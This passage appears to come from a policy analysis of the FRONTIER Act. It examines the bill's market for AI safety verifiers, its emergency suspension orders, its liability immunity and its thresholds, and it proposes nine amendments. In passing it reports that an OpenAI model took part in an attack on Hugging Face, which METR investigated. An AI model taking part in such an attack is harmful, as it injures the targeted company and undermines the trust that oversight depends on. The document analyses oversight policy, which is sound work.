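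CBS News reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed "parts" of the bill, including the independent audits, at a meeting with lawmakers. The bill offers most of what OpenAI asked for in its June blueprint, but the bill's emergency orders would sometimes take the decision to release a model away from the developer. A legislator who wants to cite OpenAI's support should first ask whether it covers those orders.

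### How big the market would be

Nobody has published a count of the developers above each threshold or a price list for the assessments, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The ones used here are deliberately simple, and readers can replace any of them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers, including the very large | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Price of a yearly compliance audit | $1m | $2m | $5m |
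| Very large developers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Price of each half-yearly assessment | $2m | $5m | $15m |
| Compliance audits, yearly total | $8m | $24m | $100m |
| Assessments, yearly total | $16m | $60m | $300m |
| Whole market | $24m | $84m | $400m |

The middle price of $5 million for an assessment is based on an assumed team of ten specialists working for six months at a full cost of $600,000 a year each, which comes to $3 million. Computing, security, management and profit make up the other $2 million.

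According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 in model credits to investigate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model had taken part. Investigating one incident is different from making a routine assessment, but if each assessment used as much, computing would account for 8 per cent of the middle price.

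OpenAI supplied those credits free, so METR relied on the company it was investigating for an expensive input that OpenAI could refuse next time. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and any investigator needs access to the company's models. METR also relied on OpenAI's product, since it used a model from the same family as the one in the attack. If models in that family share a blind spot, the investigation could have it too.

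Even at the high estimate, the market is small relative to the companies that would pay for verification, and it is precarious for the verifiers. If four verifiers equally shared the six clients in the middle estimate, each would earn $15 million a year. Losing one client, at $10 million a year, would cost a verifier two-thirds of its income.

### Whether the assessments would reduce harm

The bill allows verifiers to test models but does not clearly require it. An assessment is a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks". A verifier could arguably do all of that by reading documents and interviewing staff. A verifier working this way would probably notice that a developer had tested too little, but might miss dangers that better tests would have revealed.

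Other clauses make testing more likely. Developers must give verifiers access to their systems as well as their records, and the assessment covers models that a company uses only internally. Licence applicants must describe their benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and could make testing one of them. Whether verifiers test systems or just review paperwork therefore depends mostly on rules that have not been written yet.

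Old decisions may be hard to reconstruct. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time of the decisions. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not explicitly require a developer to record why it released a model when it makes that decision.

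The FRONTIER Act goes much further than the Illinois law in allowing the government to act on a severe finding. If a verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. Disobeying a suspension order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring a prison sentence of up to ten years.

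It is less clear what happens when the verifier finds serious faults that are not urgent. Suppose it reports that a developer's safeguards against misuse in biology are inadequate, the developer promises a small change, and the verifier judges that inadequate too. The developer has to report this verdict to the Under Secretary. But the bill itself does not order the developer to fix the fault, and leaves it to regulations to decide when correction becomes compulsory. Nor is it obvious that ignoring such an order would bring a fine, because the penalty clause lists particular parts of the verification section and does not mention the regulations. (The list also seems to contain a slip. It includes a clause that only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, and leaves out the neighbouring one on keeping records.)

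The Secretary might be able to fill this gap with an emergency order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a weak safeguard arguably creates a present risk. A developer would reply that "imminent" must mean more than that, and a court would have to decide. One option in Anthropic's framework would avoid this dispute by requiring only that the risk be significant.

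### Whether a verifier would be strict

The Gujarat experiment combined assigned auditors, payment from a common fund, repeat checks and bonuses for accuracy. The bill includes only a weak version of one of these measures.

| Safeguard | Yearly compliance auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses | No | No, though the developer must choose from licensed firms |
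| Payment comes from a common fund | No | No |
| Pay cannot depend on the result | Required | Left to regulations |
| Neither side has a financial stake in the other | Required | Left to regulations |
| A second team repeats some of the work | Not mentioned | The Under Secretary may order it |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | No |
| Bad work can cost a licence | No licence to lose | Yes |
| Injured people can sue | Ordinary law applies | Only for wilful misconduct |

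The bill has firmer conflict-of-interest rules for compliance auditors than for verifiers, which is odd because the auditors have the easier job. It bans result-based fees for auditors, but for verifiers it only instructs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. Those rules might turn out stricter, but prospective verifiers, who would know more about the work than anyone else, might spend six months commenting on them first.

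The rule on revoking licences is the best safeguard in the bill. A verifier must lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception improves on the June draft, which lacked it, because a verifier that finds a problem can now protect its licence by reporting it. California's act has no rule of this kind on revoking licences.

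The threat works only if someone finds the fault and is willing to punish it. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which could expose a lenient verifier before anyone got hurt. But the bill sets no minimum number of these assessments and provides no money for them. An official with only three or four licensed verifiers would also hesitate to close one down, because its clients might not be able to find another.

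Lawsuits will not make up for weak supervision. The bill protects a licensed verifier from claims over any catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries, and plaintiffs would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A merely careless verifier would owe them nothing. This is close to the opposite of Weil's insurance proposal, in which the checker pays when it gets the risk wrong.

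A verifier earning $15 million a year could not pay for a catastrophe, and few sensible firms would apply for a licence if one mistake could ruin them. Those are good reasons to limit verifiers' liability, but the bill's immunity removes nearly all of it.

### Who falls outside

The bill poses little threat to small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says it concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, and the thresholds support this. A company that only just counted as large would spend at least $333 million a year on AI, and a $2 million audit would add at most 0.6 per cent to that, though it would take 12 per cent of the company's annual revenue of about $17 million.

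The thresholds are more likely to miss dangerous models than to exclude competitors. A company needs both high revenue and high spending to count as very large. One that had spent $20 billion on AI in three years and earned $4 billion would not need a verifier, however capable its models were. A dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside the bill. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but only Congress could lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power.

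The supply of verifiers is the bigger worry. To license one, the Under Secretary must find that every part of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. Nobody can honestly promise that today, so an official who reads "ensure" literally might license no one. An applicant must also show independence from the AI industry, and strict rules could exclude METR and the three other evaluators that work inside OpenAI, whose experience few others can match. They couldn't easily work as subcontractors instead, because subcontractors have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules.

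The starting date makes a shortage of verifiers a bigger problem. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year of the first licence being granted to one that can take on "an engagement". Read literally, this means that licensing one small verifier with room for one client would start the year for all of them. If no others had qualified by the end of that year, five of the six developers in the middle estimate would be breaking the law through no fault of their own.

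### Amendments, and the objections to them

Each of these weaknesses has a plausible remedy, and each remedy has a cost.

1. **Require tests.** Verifiers should have to test models themselves or repeat a sample of the developer's tests, with as much free computing as the Under Secretary considers necessary. Free credits would then be a legal duty and not a favour. Developers will object that testing methods are immature and that any test written into law will soon be out of date. Congress can answer the second point by requiring tests without naming them, but the first is true, and a passed test should not count as proof of safety.
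2. **Require records.** Developers should write down the reasons for releasing a model when they decide to release it. The objection is that lawyers will then make sure the records contain nothing interesting, as they sometimes did after cyberattacks.
3. **Make someone respond to a bad verdict.** When a verifier judges a developer's response inadequate, the Under Secretary should have 30 days to order a correction, backed by the existing fines, or to publish reasons for not doing so. A mistaken verifier could delay a useful model this way, which is why a public official should make the decision.
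4. **Assign verifiers and pool the fees.** The Under Secretary could assign each developer a verifier for three years and pay for it with a levy on all very large developers. Developers will reasonably dislike opening their secrets to a firm they did not choose, and should be able to reject one with a real conflict. Guaranteed fees also make it tempting to do less work, so this amendment needs the next one.
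5. **Repeat a fifth of the assessments.** With 12 assessments a year at $5 million each, that would cost about $12 million. A second team means more people with access to sensitive models, and its disagreement would not prove the first team wrong. It should therefore repeat particular tests before arguing about the overall verdict.
6. **Limit the immunity.** Verifiers could owe damages for gross negligence up to a fixed multiple of their yearly fees, and carry insurance for that amount. Some applicants would drop out, and the rest would charge more.
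7. **Let thresholds fall as well as rise.** High spending alone should also be enough to make a developer very large. Companies will object that an official could then extend the law without a vote in Congress. A long notice period would help, as would a fixed lower limit.
8. **Match the starting date to the supply.** The duty should begin when licensed verifiers can serve every developer it covers. Slow licensing could then postpone it for ever, so the bill also needs a final date after which a public body does any assessment that no private firm can.
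9. **Keep state duties until federal ones begin.** Developers would have to prepare for the federal system while still obeying the states, which is a nuisance, but it would last only about a year.

Congress does not need all nine. If it could pass only two, the strongest evidence supports assigned verifiers and repeat checks, although that evidence is about factory pollution. If the evidence were equal, I would choose an order to correct faults as the third, since an honest report achieves little if everyone is free to ignore it.

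### Data for a review after three years

A review three years after the bill became law would come too early. Suppose it became law on 1 January 2027. The licensing rules would be due at the end of June, and the first licence might follow six months later. Developers would then have until the end of 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first reports might not appear until the middle of 2029. By January 2030, when the review would be due, there might be 12 reports. The three years should run from the first report instead, which would give Congress about 36 reports to review.

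The bill already asks the Government Accountability Office for a yearly report on how many verifiers hold licences, how much work they can take on, what keeps others out and how independent they are. That covers the health of the market. It does not cover whether the assessments make models safer, so Congress should also require:

- the price of each assessment, the staff hours and computing it used, and who paid for them;
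- which tests the verifier ran itself, and which results it took from the developer;
- every serious fault it found, whether the developer corrected it and how long that took;
- how often repeat checks disagreed with the original findings;
- every change of verifier, with the result of the last report before the change;
- serious incidents involving models that a verifier had recently judged acceptable.

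Collection should start before the assessments, because without earlier figures nobody could tell whether developers had begun to correct faults faster. The bill exempts assessment reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests, so Congress would also have to order publication. With only six companies, even anonymous totals may reveal which company did what, so some details would have to go to Congress in confidence.

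Thirty-six reports are too few for reliable statistics, but one person could read them all. If developers mostly change verifiers after a bad report, Congress should stop letting them choose their verifiers. If verifiers find faults that developers leave uncorrected, the power to order corrections should be strengthened. If verifiers report hardly any serious faults in three years, the Under Secretary should give them a model in which researchers have planted flaws and see how many they find.
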